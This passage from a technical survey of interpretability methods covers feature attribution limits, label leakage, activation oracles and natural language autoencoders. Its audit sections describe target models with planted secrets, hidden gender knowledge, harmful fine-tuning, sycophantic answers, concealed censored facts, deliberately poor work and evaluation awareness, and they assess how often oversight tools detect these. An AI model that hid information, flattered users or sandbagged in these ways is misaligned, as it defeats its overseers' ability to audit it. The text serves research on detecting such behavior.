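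*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are complete, meaning that the credits add up to the change in output from a baseline, and linear, meaning that inputs with separate effects get separate credit. Suppose a lender's network might either raise or lower an applicant's chance of a loan as income rises. For any credit that income could receive, there is a network that raises the chance near this applicant and another that lowers it, and the method assigns income exactly that credit in both. So in the worst case, a test based only on the credit detects a behavior no more often than it raises a false alarm.

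The theorem requires a family of networks flexible enough to include these counterexamples, but networks trained on real data might not resemble them. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tables of data and three image collections, with ten networks for each. They used SHAP and simpler methods to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The simpler methods, which examine only small changes, did better on some of the tables but not on the images.

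FastSHAP's default surrogate can break the linearity condition when inputs are correlated, so the theorem doesn't always apply to it. This doesn't help an auditor, because the surrogate breaks the condition by crediting inputs the target doesn't use, as in the hospital example. Exact Shapley values satisfy both conditions when the value function follows the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the target directly. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether ten pixels of a watermark affect the output. If the output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs give the auditor a more than 90 percent chance of detecting a change larger than 1 percent, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method best suits narrow questions. A Shapley explainer could help an auditor decide which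 inputs to test.

Retraining the target can also change which input has the highest SHAP value. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that this happened in 68 percent of 77 public datasets when training started from a different random seed. SHAP can be correct for both networks, since correlated inputs let the networks reach similar predictions in different ways. An auditor therefore has to repeat the explanation after each retraining.

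*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses amortized explainers to compare several ways of representing missing inputs under identical conditions, so that differences between slow algorithms don't distort the comparison.

### When the explanation already knows the class

FastSHAP produces a separate list of credits for each possible class, so someone has to choose which list to read. If the choice depends on the correct answer, the explanation can contain information that the input does not. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath call this label leakage.

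In one example, a patient's discharge summary implies a 55 percent chance of readmission and includes the phrase "denies chest pain". An explanation of the class "readmitted" gives "denies" a low score because the word lowers that probability. A reader who sees only the highest-scoring words would see "chest pain" without "denies", and the risk would appear to be 80 percent.

Lemma 1 states that a class-specific explanation can predict the true class better, on average, than the full input does. In the proof, *x*₁ is a random number between 0 and 1, *x*₂ is always 0.5, and the true class is 1 with probability (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2. The explanation shows *x*₁ when *x*₁ supports the true class, and otherwise shows *x*₂, which is uninformative. The table shows the calculation for *x*₁ = 0.2.

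| True answer | How often | Input shown | Probability of true answer, shown input | Probability of true answer, both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | *x*₂ | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 65% | *x*₁ | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The average log-probability of the true answer is −0.52 with the explanation and −0.65 with both inputs. Hiding an input appears to improve the prediction only because the explainer had access to the answer and removed evidence against it.

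Lemma 2 shows that this can't happen when the explanation depends on the input alone. The answer then affects the explanation only through the input, and processing the input can't add information about the answer. So the average log-probability from the shown inputs is at most the value from the full input.

One remedy is to explain the class that the target predicts, which requires no knowledge of the true answer. By Lemma 2, such an explanation can't outperform the full input on average. But Lemma 3 shows that it can make the predicted class look too likely in some cases. In the proof's example, *x*₁ is 1 in 80 percent of cases and *x*₂ is 1 in half. The probability of class 1 is 1 when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, and 0.5 otherwise. A perfect model always predicts class 1. The explanation shows *x*₁ when *x*₁ is 1, and *x*₂ when *x*₁ is 0.

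| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Input shown | Apparent probability of class 1 | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | *x*₁ | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | *x*₁ | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | *x*₂ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | *x*₂ | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Half of all cases fall in the first and last rows, where the explanation makes the prediction look much safer than it is.

Encoding puts information in the choice of inputs, and only someone who knows how the explainer chooses can use it. Leakage misleads a reader who relies only on the visible values, because the evidence against the class is missing. Withholding the class from the explainer prevents true-label leakage but not encoding, since L2X encodes without receiving a class. A separate evaluator such as EVAL-X can't learn a code, but it can give a leaking explanation a high score. Both problems can occur together, as in the Lemma 1 example, where anyone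 who knows the rule and sees *x*₁ = 0.2 can be certain that the answer is 0.

### One explanation for all the classes

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath propose two methods that explain the whole set of probabilities instead of one class. Both compute Shapley values with a new value function:

*v*(S) = −KL( probabilities from the full input ‖ probabilities from S )

A subset now scores well if it leads to nearly the same probabilities as the full input. In the readmission example, hiding "denies" changes the probability from 55 to 80 percent, which lowers the score by 0.16 nats. Restoring the word after all the others therefore gives it +0.16, and it counts as important because it corrects the reader's estimate. An explanation of "readmitted" would instead give it −0.25.

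SHAP-KL calculates these values separately for each case. FastSHAP-KL trains an explainer to predict them, with the same loss as FastSHAP but only one list of credits per case.

The researchers tested ten methods on heart recordings (ECGs), retinal images and hospital discharge summaries. They gave a surrogate the top-ranked 1 percent of each input, then 5 percent, and so on up to the full input, and measured the log-probability of the true class at each step. When the class-specific methods explained the true class, many of them scored higher with part of the input than with all of it. Label leakage could cause this, and so could an imperfect surrogate. Leakage is the likelier cause of the larger excesses, because SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, which can't leak the label on average, rose only slightly above the full-input score.

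The class-specific methods then explained the predicted class instead. The table gives the average log-probability across all the steps, and scores closer to zero are better. SHAP-S is the slow, class-specific counterpart of SHAP-KL.

| Method | ECGs | Retinal images | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
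| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |

The KL versions did better on the ECGs and images but slightly worse on the text. The scores on retinal images are poor, since giving each of the five classes equal probability would score −1.61. One likely reason is that 73.5 percent of the original images were normal, while the test set had equal numbers from each class.

Class-specific explanations remain useful when the class is the same for every case. A chemist may want to know which parts of a molecule lead a network to predict that it will stop bacterial growth, and an auditor may want to know what raises the probability of a particular output. But when the class changes from case to case, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath advise reading the explanations for all the other classes too, though they concede that this may be an unrealistic burden.

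## Do explainers that answer questions about activations describe the model or its input?

Selections and Shapley values describe a network's inputs. An auditor of a language model may also want to know things that the input doesn't contain, such as whether the model represents the prompt as a test. Researchers built activation oracles for such questions. These are language models that receive another model's activations and answer written questions about them, such as "What is the secret word?"

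Activations also preserve much of the text the target has just processed. An oracle could recover that text and answer from it, and researchers call this text inversion. Many of its answers would be correct, but the auditor could have learned the same things by reading the text.

### From pasted activations to trained oracles

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation for each token at every layer. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) proposed using the model itself to put these activations into words. Suppose the model processes a sentence about Paris. The method copies the activation at "Paris" into a second run of the model with the prompt "The name of the city is". The model's completion of that prompt serves as the explanation.

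Patchscopes needs no training when both runs use the same model, but that model has never learned to read activations pasted in this way. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, adds that training. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model writes an instruction for the target, such as "talk like a pirate", along with a question about the instruction and the answer. The target reads the instruction, and the explainer learns to answer the question from the target's activations.

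Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended this training to more kinds of questions in *Activation Oracles*. Their oracle starts as a copy of the target. Its prompt contains the question and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation. At each placeholder, the method adds the target's activation *a* to the oracle's own activation *h* in an early layer:

new activation = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *a* / ‖*a*‖

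The bars stand for the length of a vector. If *h* has length 10 and *a* has length 250, the method shrinks *a* to length 10 before adding it. The oracle therefore receives the direction of *a* but not its original length.

Training used a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle must give |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about an instruction | 64,000 | How the target will behave, for example that it will talk like a pirate |
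| Yes-or-no questions | 336,000 | Whether the text is positive, true, in the past tense and so on |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The 1 to 50 tokens before or after the activations |

In all three tasks, the correct answer depends on the text, not on how the target processed it. An oracle that reconstructed the text perfectly and answered from it would score as well as one that tracked the target's processing. In an online discussion of *Activation Oracles*, one of the researchers defended the context task, arguing that recovering a text is trivial for a model that can see it but hard from activations alone, so the task forces the oracle to learn to read activations.

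### Finding planted secrets

The researchers tested their oracles on models with planted secrets. In the Taboo test, the target model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The researchers told the target to state the word, took the activation at the marker that opens its reply, and asked the oracle for the word. In another test, the target had information about the user's gender but did not reveal it. The oracle was right in 97 percent of cases when it received the activations from the whole prompt.

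A harder test used target models that had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the target's and gave the oracle the difference. An AI investigator then used the oracle's descriptions to try to work out what had changed. It scored 2 out of 5 on average, the same as when it used a specialized method. A score of 2 meant that the investigator had identified the subject of the training but hadn't noticed anything wrong with it. Higher scores were almost impossible because only one of the six models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions at a significant rate.

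Karvonen and colleagues report that the best oracles matched or beat every other method that uses a model's internals across the four audit tests. On three of the four, the oracles also matched or beat the best method that only prompts the target. The exception was a test in which the target received a secret instruction in coded form. The researchers' best guess is that the target had learned this task imperfectly, so its activations did not contain the whole instruction.

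The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, before anyone planted the secrets. In the Taboo test, the secret word also appears nowhere in the prompt, so an oracle can't find it by recovering the prompt. This is the best evidence that oracles read something from the target model itself.

### A reader that gets only the text

Earlier evaluations mostly used questions about general knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether answering those questions required access to activations. They call information about a model privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

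In a typical question, the target reads a text about the United States and the explainer must name the country's currency. For comparison, the researchers gave the text and the question, but no activations, to an ordinary copy of the same language model. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of facts, for two models with about eight billion weights each.

| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
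|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA-style tuning | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Overall, access to activations gave no advantage, but results varied by task. On Llama 3, the tuned explainer was significantly better than the text-only reader at naming athletes' sports and positions, and significantly worse at naming the countries that foods come from. The explainer can also draw on its own knowledge. It already knows that the United States uses the dollar, so to answer a question about the currency, it only has to recover the country's name from the activations. A correct answer therefore shows that the activations contain the name, but not that they contain anything about money.

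The researchers next tested whether activations contain enough of the text to answer the questions. They trained a separate network on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at one layer of Llama 3. An ordinary copy of Llama 3 then answered the questions from the reconstruction. When the reconstruction used activations from every token, Llama 3 was right 64 percent of the time on average, the same as with the original text. The tuned explainer was right 61 percent of the time using activations from the same layer.

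With a single activation, the reconstructions were less accurate, and answers based on them matched Patchscopes on only about half of the tasks. That comparison favors Patchscopes because it produces one answer for each layer it pastes into and is scored as correct if any of them is right.

The experiment shows that text inversion could account for the explainers' scores, but it doesn't show that the explainers work this way. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses separate networks for the two steps. One turns the activation into text without seeing the question, and the other answers the question from that text alone. A leading question therefore can't influence how the activation is turned into text. But training a network to reconstruct the input does little to make it include anything the target inferred from that input.

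### When the target and the explainer know different facts

Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of invented people to separate information stored in the target from information stored in the explainer. Each person had a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. The explainer was not trained on the biographies, so it could give these facts correctly only by using the target's activations or by guessing.

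The data had three versions. In the first, the facts fit the names, so someone called Ahmed Hassan might come from Egypt. The second shuffled the facts among the people, and the third used made-up names and made-up facts. The table gives the share of correct answers on Llama 3, averaged over the six facts.

| Facts about the people | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA-style tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
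| Fit the names | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The tuned explainer's accuracy fell from 33 to 4 percent when the facts could no longer be guessed from the names. If its answers had come from the target's knowledge, shuffling should have made little difference, because the target had learned the shuffled facts too. Patchscopes kept some accuracy, mostly on sports and board games, where there are few plausible answers and its many attempts help. The explainers' answers about the shuffled people fit the original facts better than the shuffled ones, although this target had never learned the original facts.

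They then reversed the mismatch by training the explainer, but not the target, on the made-up people. A faithful explainer should then have failed. Instead, the tuned explainer gave the "correct" answer in 12 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the type of fact. Each type had at most ten possible answers, so some of these were probably lucky guesses. But none of them can have come from information in the target, because it had not been trained on these facts.

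Karvonen and colleagues got a more favorable result from their own version of the shuffled test. The target's prompt contained only "My name is" and a name. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent without oracle training to about 14 percent with all three training tasks. Accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35 percent. These figures are low, but text inversion can't explain the improvement, because the facts tested were in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training.

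It is unclear how well an explainer could do on this test. The targets answered over 80 percent of direct questions about the people correctly but only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get 50 percent. They may not retrieve someone's favorite food until they are asked about it, so the activations at the name might not contain it. In related data, Li and colleagues had found that even linear probes, each a weighted sum of an activation's numbers trained to answer one question, were right only 25 percent of the time.

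Text inversion also does not explain a result for natural language autoencoders, which describe activations without receiving a question. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same conversation to three versions of a model, each hiding a different word, and the explanations differed.

So explainers can get privileged information from activations, but not reliably. When an oracle is right only 35 percent of the time, most of its answers are wrong, and the wrong ones look like the right ones. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the answers are plain text with no sign of how certain the oracle is.

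### Oracles on ordinary reasoning

A model with a planted secret may be unusually easy to read, because training on one narrow subject can shift all of its activations in the same direction. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) therefore tested the publicly released oracles on more ordinary behavior in Qwen3-32B, an open Alibaba model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

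Many of the oracle's answers were too vague to be wrong. A longer write-up, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports that a language model judge rated 49.4 percent of them generic. When asked what the target was unsure about, the oracle often answered that the target was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any math problem. More specific answers were often false. While the target worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the target was considering "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens".

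The researchers also designed three tests in which recovering nearby text wouldn't help.

In the first, the target solved an arithmetic problem without writing out any steps, and the oracle had to predict its answer. The oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. For example, it output "the number 10" both when the true answer was −8,369 and when it was 138. The oracle may have failed on the hardest problems because the target had not worked them out in advance, but it also failed on 1 + 1.

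The second test was for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The researchers chose questions on which the target changed its answer after the user hinted at a preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the hint. The oracle separated these responses from honest ones with an AUC of 0.60 when given activations from the whole response, and did worse with activations from most other positions. A probe reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training data, which probably inflated the figure.

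The third test kept the tokens the same and changed the information available to the target. One version of a problem gave the target a swimming pool's length and width (25 by 10 meters), and the other gave only its area. The researchers took neutral phrases from the reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and put the same ones into both versions. They asked the oracle whether the target was missing information, and its answer was the same for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. This result is harder to interpret because the target might not have been representing the missing information at that point, in which case even a perfect oracle would have given the same answer twice.

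The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why the target was about to reconsider a step. It gave a correct and specific reason for 230 of 2,300 such moments. About 100 of these remained after the researchers removed those a language model could answer from the preceding text. In 15 cases, they also edited earlier reasoning to give the target a different reason to reconsider, without changing the tokens under examination. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight, each time by repeating a keyword from just before those tokens.

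Another experiment removed the activations. Qwen3 often withholds facts on topics politically sensitive in China, and the researchers asked an oracle whether Qwen3 was hiding anything about three of these topics. The oracle detected censorship in five of nine trials with activations and in seven of nine without. It began as a copy of Qwen3, so it already had the censored facts in its weights, and its training seems to have weakened its tendency to withhold them. Nine trials are too few to show that removing activations helps, but they show that the oracle could give the right answer without them.

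The oracles succeeded at one task that resembles finding a planted secret. The researchers added a small "pirate" direction to the target's activations, too weak to visibly change its text. The oracle described the target as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean", while a language model that read only the text did not detect the change. This supports the suspicion that models with planted secrets are easy cases, but it also shows that an oracle can detect changes not visible in the output.

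### Is the training data to blame?

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) traces many of these faults to the LatentQA data. Its questions are about details of a complicated prompt, and the activations may not contain the answers, so an oracle trained on them learns to guess. The questions also concern the prompt's content rather than how the target reasons about it.

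Their replacement uses the target's own written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits this reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausible to answer from the target's activations on that text. For example, the first part might end just before the target identifies a mistake, and the question might ask what the target will do next.

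The researchers also ran context prediction on text generated by the target rather than on web pages, supplied activations from five neighboring layers, and doubled the strength of the inserted activations. To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of 11 tests that includes Taboo, sycophancy, arithmetic and identical tokens from different contexts. They adjusted scores for chance, so guessing earns about zero.

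With all four changes, the average rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. Doubling the insertion strength raised a score for avoiding false claims from 79 to 85 percent. The benefit of more layers is less certain, because the conference abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* says they did not substantially improve results on later tests. The researchers call the gains in capability marginal and say the new oracles still hallucinate frequently.

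They also argue that earlier tests underestimated the oracles. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a 40 percent probability for every sycophantic response and 10 percent for every honest one. It always answers "No", so its accuracy is 50 percent, yet its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. This can't fully explain the earlier study's poor result on sycophancy, because that result was already an AUC.

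The number of activations given to the oracle also matters. When asked why the target was about to reconsider, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. A language model that read the full text scored below 2.10.

Repeating a question can filter out some false answers. On Taboo, the oracle named the right word 46.6 percent of the time. When the researchers drew ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed, 94.3 percent of the accepted words were right, but only 19.4 percent of cases passed. The filter would not catch an error that the oracle repeats consistently, such as answering "10" for every sum.

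The wording of a question can also change the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles on the LatentQA data, and scores shifted by about ten points when they reworded a question. For a target that had deliberately done poor work, they asked either why the assistant had given its answer or whether ethical concern was the reason. The second question suggests an explanation that the oracle can repeat or build on. Their simple training recipe, with its single set of questions, probably made the oracles more sensitive to wording.

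In the same experiments, some oracles were first trained on millions of examples to reproduce the text before an activation. On one test, these oracles tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question. Newer training methods still rely heavily on text prediction. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), 62.5 percent of the oracle's training examples involve predicting web text, the target's responses or the next step in the target's reasoning.

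### Controls for an audit question

Suppose an auditor asks an oracle whether the target believes it is being evaluated, and the oracle answers yes for 80 of 100 test conversations. Several controls can show where those answers come from.

| Control | What the auditor does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | Asks the oracle the same question with nothing inserted | It still usually says yes |
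| Text only | Gives the conversation to a model that receives no activations | It says yes for the same conversations |
| Same text, different state | Inserts activations from identical tokens in different contexts | The answer stays the same |
| Mismatched knowledge | Tests the oracle on a target that knows different facts | The answers match what the oracle knows |

An oracle may also favor whichever option comes last in a question, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks about both "evaluation or deployment" and "deployment or evaluation" and averages the results. Jakkli and colleagues want the no-activation control to become standard. It takes little compute, and if an oracle fails it, the oracle's answers give the auditor no evidence about the target.

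The text-only control is harder to interpret. A target's activations depend only on its text and weights unless someone alters them, so a text-only reader that is a copy of the target can compute the same activations. Bauer and colleagues trained such a reader on the same tasks as their oracle and found similar performance, though they don't consider the result strong evidence. Similar performance could mean that the oracle only recovers text, or that both models have access to the same internal state. The difference hardly matters for monitoring a model, since reading the text would work just as well. But it is important when auditing a model that has since learned something new, because a copy of the old model can't compute the new one's activations. Mismatched knowledge is therefore the more informative control.

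None of these controls rules out a subtler error, in which the oracle draws its own conclusion and attributes it to the target. Anthropic's post *Activation Oracles* gives the example of a target that has noticed several facts about a user but has not concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine those facts and report that the target thinks the user is Irish. Its answer would still depend on real information in the activations. In the same way, an oracle might find signs of a test in the activations and report that the target suspected a test when it had not.

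A linear probe is less likely to make this mistake, because it has little capacity to make inferences. Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles trained for a narrow task matched linear probes but never significantly exceeded them. If an auditor can state a question in advance and has labeled examples for it, a probe therefore takes less compute and is easier to trust. An oracle is more useful when the auditor has no labeled examples, but then the auditor has no known answers to check it against.

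## How does an explainer trained by reconstruction work?

Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, so their training covers only what researchers can already check. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need known answers. One network describes an activation in words, another rebuilds the activation from that description, and the score depends only on how well the rebuilt activation matches the original. Researchers can copy activations out of any model they run, so they get plenty of training examples without labeling what they mean.

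An auditor doesn't have to ask an NLA a question, which helps early in an audit, when suspicions are still vague. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is also stronger evidence than an oracle's answer, because the answer may only repeat what the question suggested.

*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) compares the method to translating a sentence into another language and back, which should give roughly the original. Chalnev trained a version on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Anthropic's researchers independently developed a very similar design and trained theirs on three Claude models.

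### From activation to text and back

An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the target. The target itself stays unchanged.

The first part, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. A language model normally turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before its first layer. The method replaces one token's embedding in the prompt with the activation. The verbalizer then writes an explanation made up of four or five short snippets of text.

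The second part, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target cut off after the layer that produced the activation. It reads the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and a learned formula converts its last activation into an estimate of the original activation. It never receives the original activation or the text that the target was processing.

If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the estimate, training minimizes the average squared error:

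loss = E[ ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² ]

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If *h* is (0.6, 0.8) and *ĥ* is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. The method scales every activation to length 1 before computing the error, so only its direction matters.

A squared error is hard to interpret without a comparison. Researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the NLA with a system that always guesses the average activation:

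FVE = 1 − (loss of the NLA) / (loss of guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.80 and the NLA gives 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.80 = 0.70. Perfect reconstruction would score 1. The FVE compares vectors, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70 percent of the claims in the explanations are true.

### Two networks, two kinds of update

In each training step, the verbalizer writes explanations for a batch of activations, the reconstructor estimates the activations, and both networks adjust their weights.

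The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Its input is the explanation, and the correct output is the original activation.

The verbalizer can't learn this way, because no gradient passes through a choice of words. Like INVASE's selector, it learns by reinforcement learning, using the rewards for the outputs it tries. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare explanations of the same activation with each other. Suppose four explanations lead to squared errors of 0.20, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30, which average 0.25. Training makes the first explanation more likely and the last one less likely, and has little effect on the other two. Like INVASE's baseline, this comparison removes much of the effect of an activation being hard to describe.

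Each update to the verbalizer treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer. But over many steps the two networks adapt to each other, as a selector and predictor do, so they could in principle develop a private code. The researchers' own tests found little evidence of one.

### Learning to write before learning to reconstruct

A plain copy of the target has never received an activation in place of a word's embedding, so it responds to one with nonsense. In some early runs that started from such a copy, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each shortened passage. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the target's activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

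The prompt for these summaries asks Claude for the content of the passage, and also which features a language model would use to predict the next words and what that model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. Claude sees only the passage, so its answers about the model are guesses. For a passage that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", its summary noted that the name of the Joseon dynasty needed completing. These guesses are part of the reason an NLA's explanations read like reports of a model's thoughts. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt introduces unknown biases, and they mostly used ordinary text instead of chats, where Claude might have read more into the assistant's behavior.

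The warm start typically brings the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs in the paper.

During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the text readable by growing as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from their values at the end of the warm start. The penalty uses KL divergence, which for a single chosen word is the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. Raising the probability of "rabbit" from 20 percent to 40 percent adds a penalty of log 2, or 0.69. Raising a meaningless string from 0.01 percent to 40 percent adds log 4,000, or 8.3. A multiplier sets the penalty's weight relative to reconstruction.

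Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, tested how much of Claude's guesswork survives the later training. Working with Qwen2.5-7B, they ended every summary with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated the statement, but reinforcement learning removed it from every explanation in fewer than 100 rounds. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the text of the summaries, which should be harder to remove. Only 9 percent of explanations mentioned Carthage after 100 rounds, and 0.6 percent after 200.

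These explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and the remarks about Carthage used up space without helping reconstruction. Training would do less to remove a bias that takes no extra words or happens to help the reconstructor. Chalnev used a different warm start, in which the explainer answered questions about activations and predicted nearby words, and suspects that the starting task matters a great deal. If the explainer starts out guessing the original text, later training may only make it better at guessing.

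### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues illustrate the system with a couplet. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They examined the activation at the line break because earlier research on Claude Haiku 3.5 had found that that model represents possible rhymes before it starts the second line.

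The verbalizer turned this activation into five snippets. All of them mentioned a rabbit, and the last gave possible endings such as "He was a hungry rabbit". The target had not yet written "rabbit", so the explanation suggested that it was planning ahead. But the snippets also described the couplet as a joke and included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the prompt.

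To test whether the plan affected the rhyme, the researchers edited the explanation. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and left the rest as it was. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers subtracted the original version from the edited one. The difference, Δ, is a direction that stands for the edit. They added it to the target's real activation at the line break:

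new activation = *h* + α × ‖*h*‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength, so at 0.5 the added vector is half as long as the activation. Using the difference also largely cancels errors common to both reconstructions.

At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers say the steering works roughly half the time. Some failures were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit didn't give the model a fully coherent new plan.

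Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, where the NLA was trained at the layer that earlier work had linked to planning. An activation from another layer may encode the plan without having much influence on it.

The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into a direction that changes the target's output in the expected way. It's weaker evidence that the verbalizer read a plan from the activation, because a verbalizer that had guessed "rabbit" from "carrot" and "grab it" would have given the researchers the same word to edit. The result also doesn't support the rest of the explanation, since the white jacket was in both versions.

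Adding a "mouse" direction might also make the word more likely in any context. The researchers raise this possibility and describe a second experiment that avoids it. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. They then edited the explanation so that it described even numbers as penalized instead of rewarded. Steering with this edit produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector, although the edit didn't name any number to output.

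Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which adding the vector works like telling the model in a prompt that even numbers are penalized. The model would respond the same way whether the original activation contained a belief, a copy of the instructions or only a tendency toward certain outputs. The weaker reading seems right because the experiment doesn't distinguish these cases. The model's behavior in this experiment is also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

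### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

Chalnev noticed that descriptions often keep the structure of a scene but change its details. For a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. Yet the descriptions were specific enough to identify the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7 percent of cases.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied such errors in the Opus 4.6 NLA. They ran it on ordinary text and had Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims and check them against the text. Haiku 4.5 misjudged some claims, but the differences between types of claim are large. The examples below concern one passage, about Korean historical records. The percentages cover all the passages and are the ones Zhang and Turner cite.

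| Type of claim | Example | True |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named person or thing | The text mentions a man named Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | The text contains a certain quotation | 24% |

Most false claims were still related to the passage. For example, the NLA named a real collection of Joseon records that the passage didn't mention.

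The researchers looked for a way to tell true claims from false ones. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how often claims from the final token had also appeared at earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more often true. This supports reading for repeated themes, but neighboring activations are similar, so errors can recur too.

They also deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims hurt it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. A false claim that is close to the truth, such as the wrong king from the right dynasty, evidently still helps the reconstructor. These differences hold on average but are noisy in single explanations, so an auditor can't reliably use them to decide which claim to believe.

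The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, although training should gradually favor true claims if they help more. Other researchers got worse results when they repeated the training on smaller open models. In Zhang and Turner's run, the share of claims that were plausible given the text fell from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent at the end. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs for three models and found that unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose. The text contradicted or failed to support 78 to 84 percent of the claims from these NLAs, and 76 to 93 percent of those from the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released. The models and judges differ too much to compare these rates directly with those for Claude, but an auditor cannot assume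 that the rate of false claims will stay flat for a new NLA.

Training can reward accuracy directly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) added a reward for claims that a language model judge could verify. When this reward was applied throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims but became vague. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA named two wrong universities, while the new one described an "academic event or presentation announcement". Using the reward only for a final 50 rounds made claims substantially more accurate with little added vagueness.

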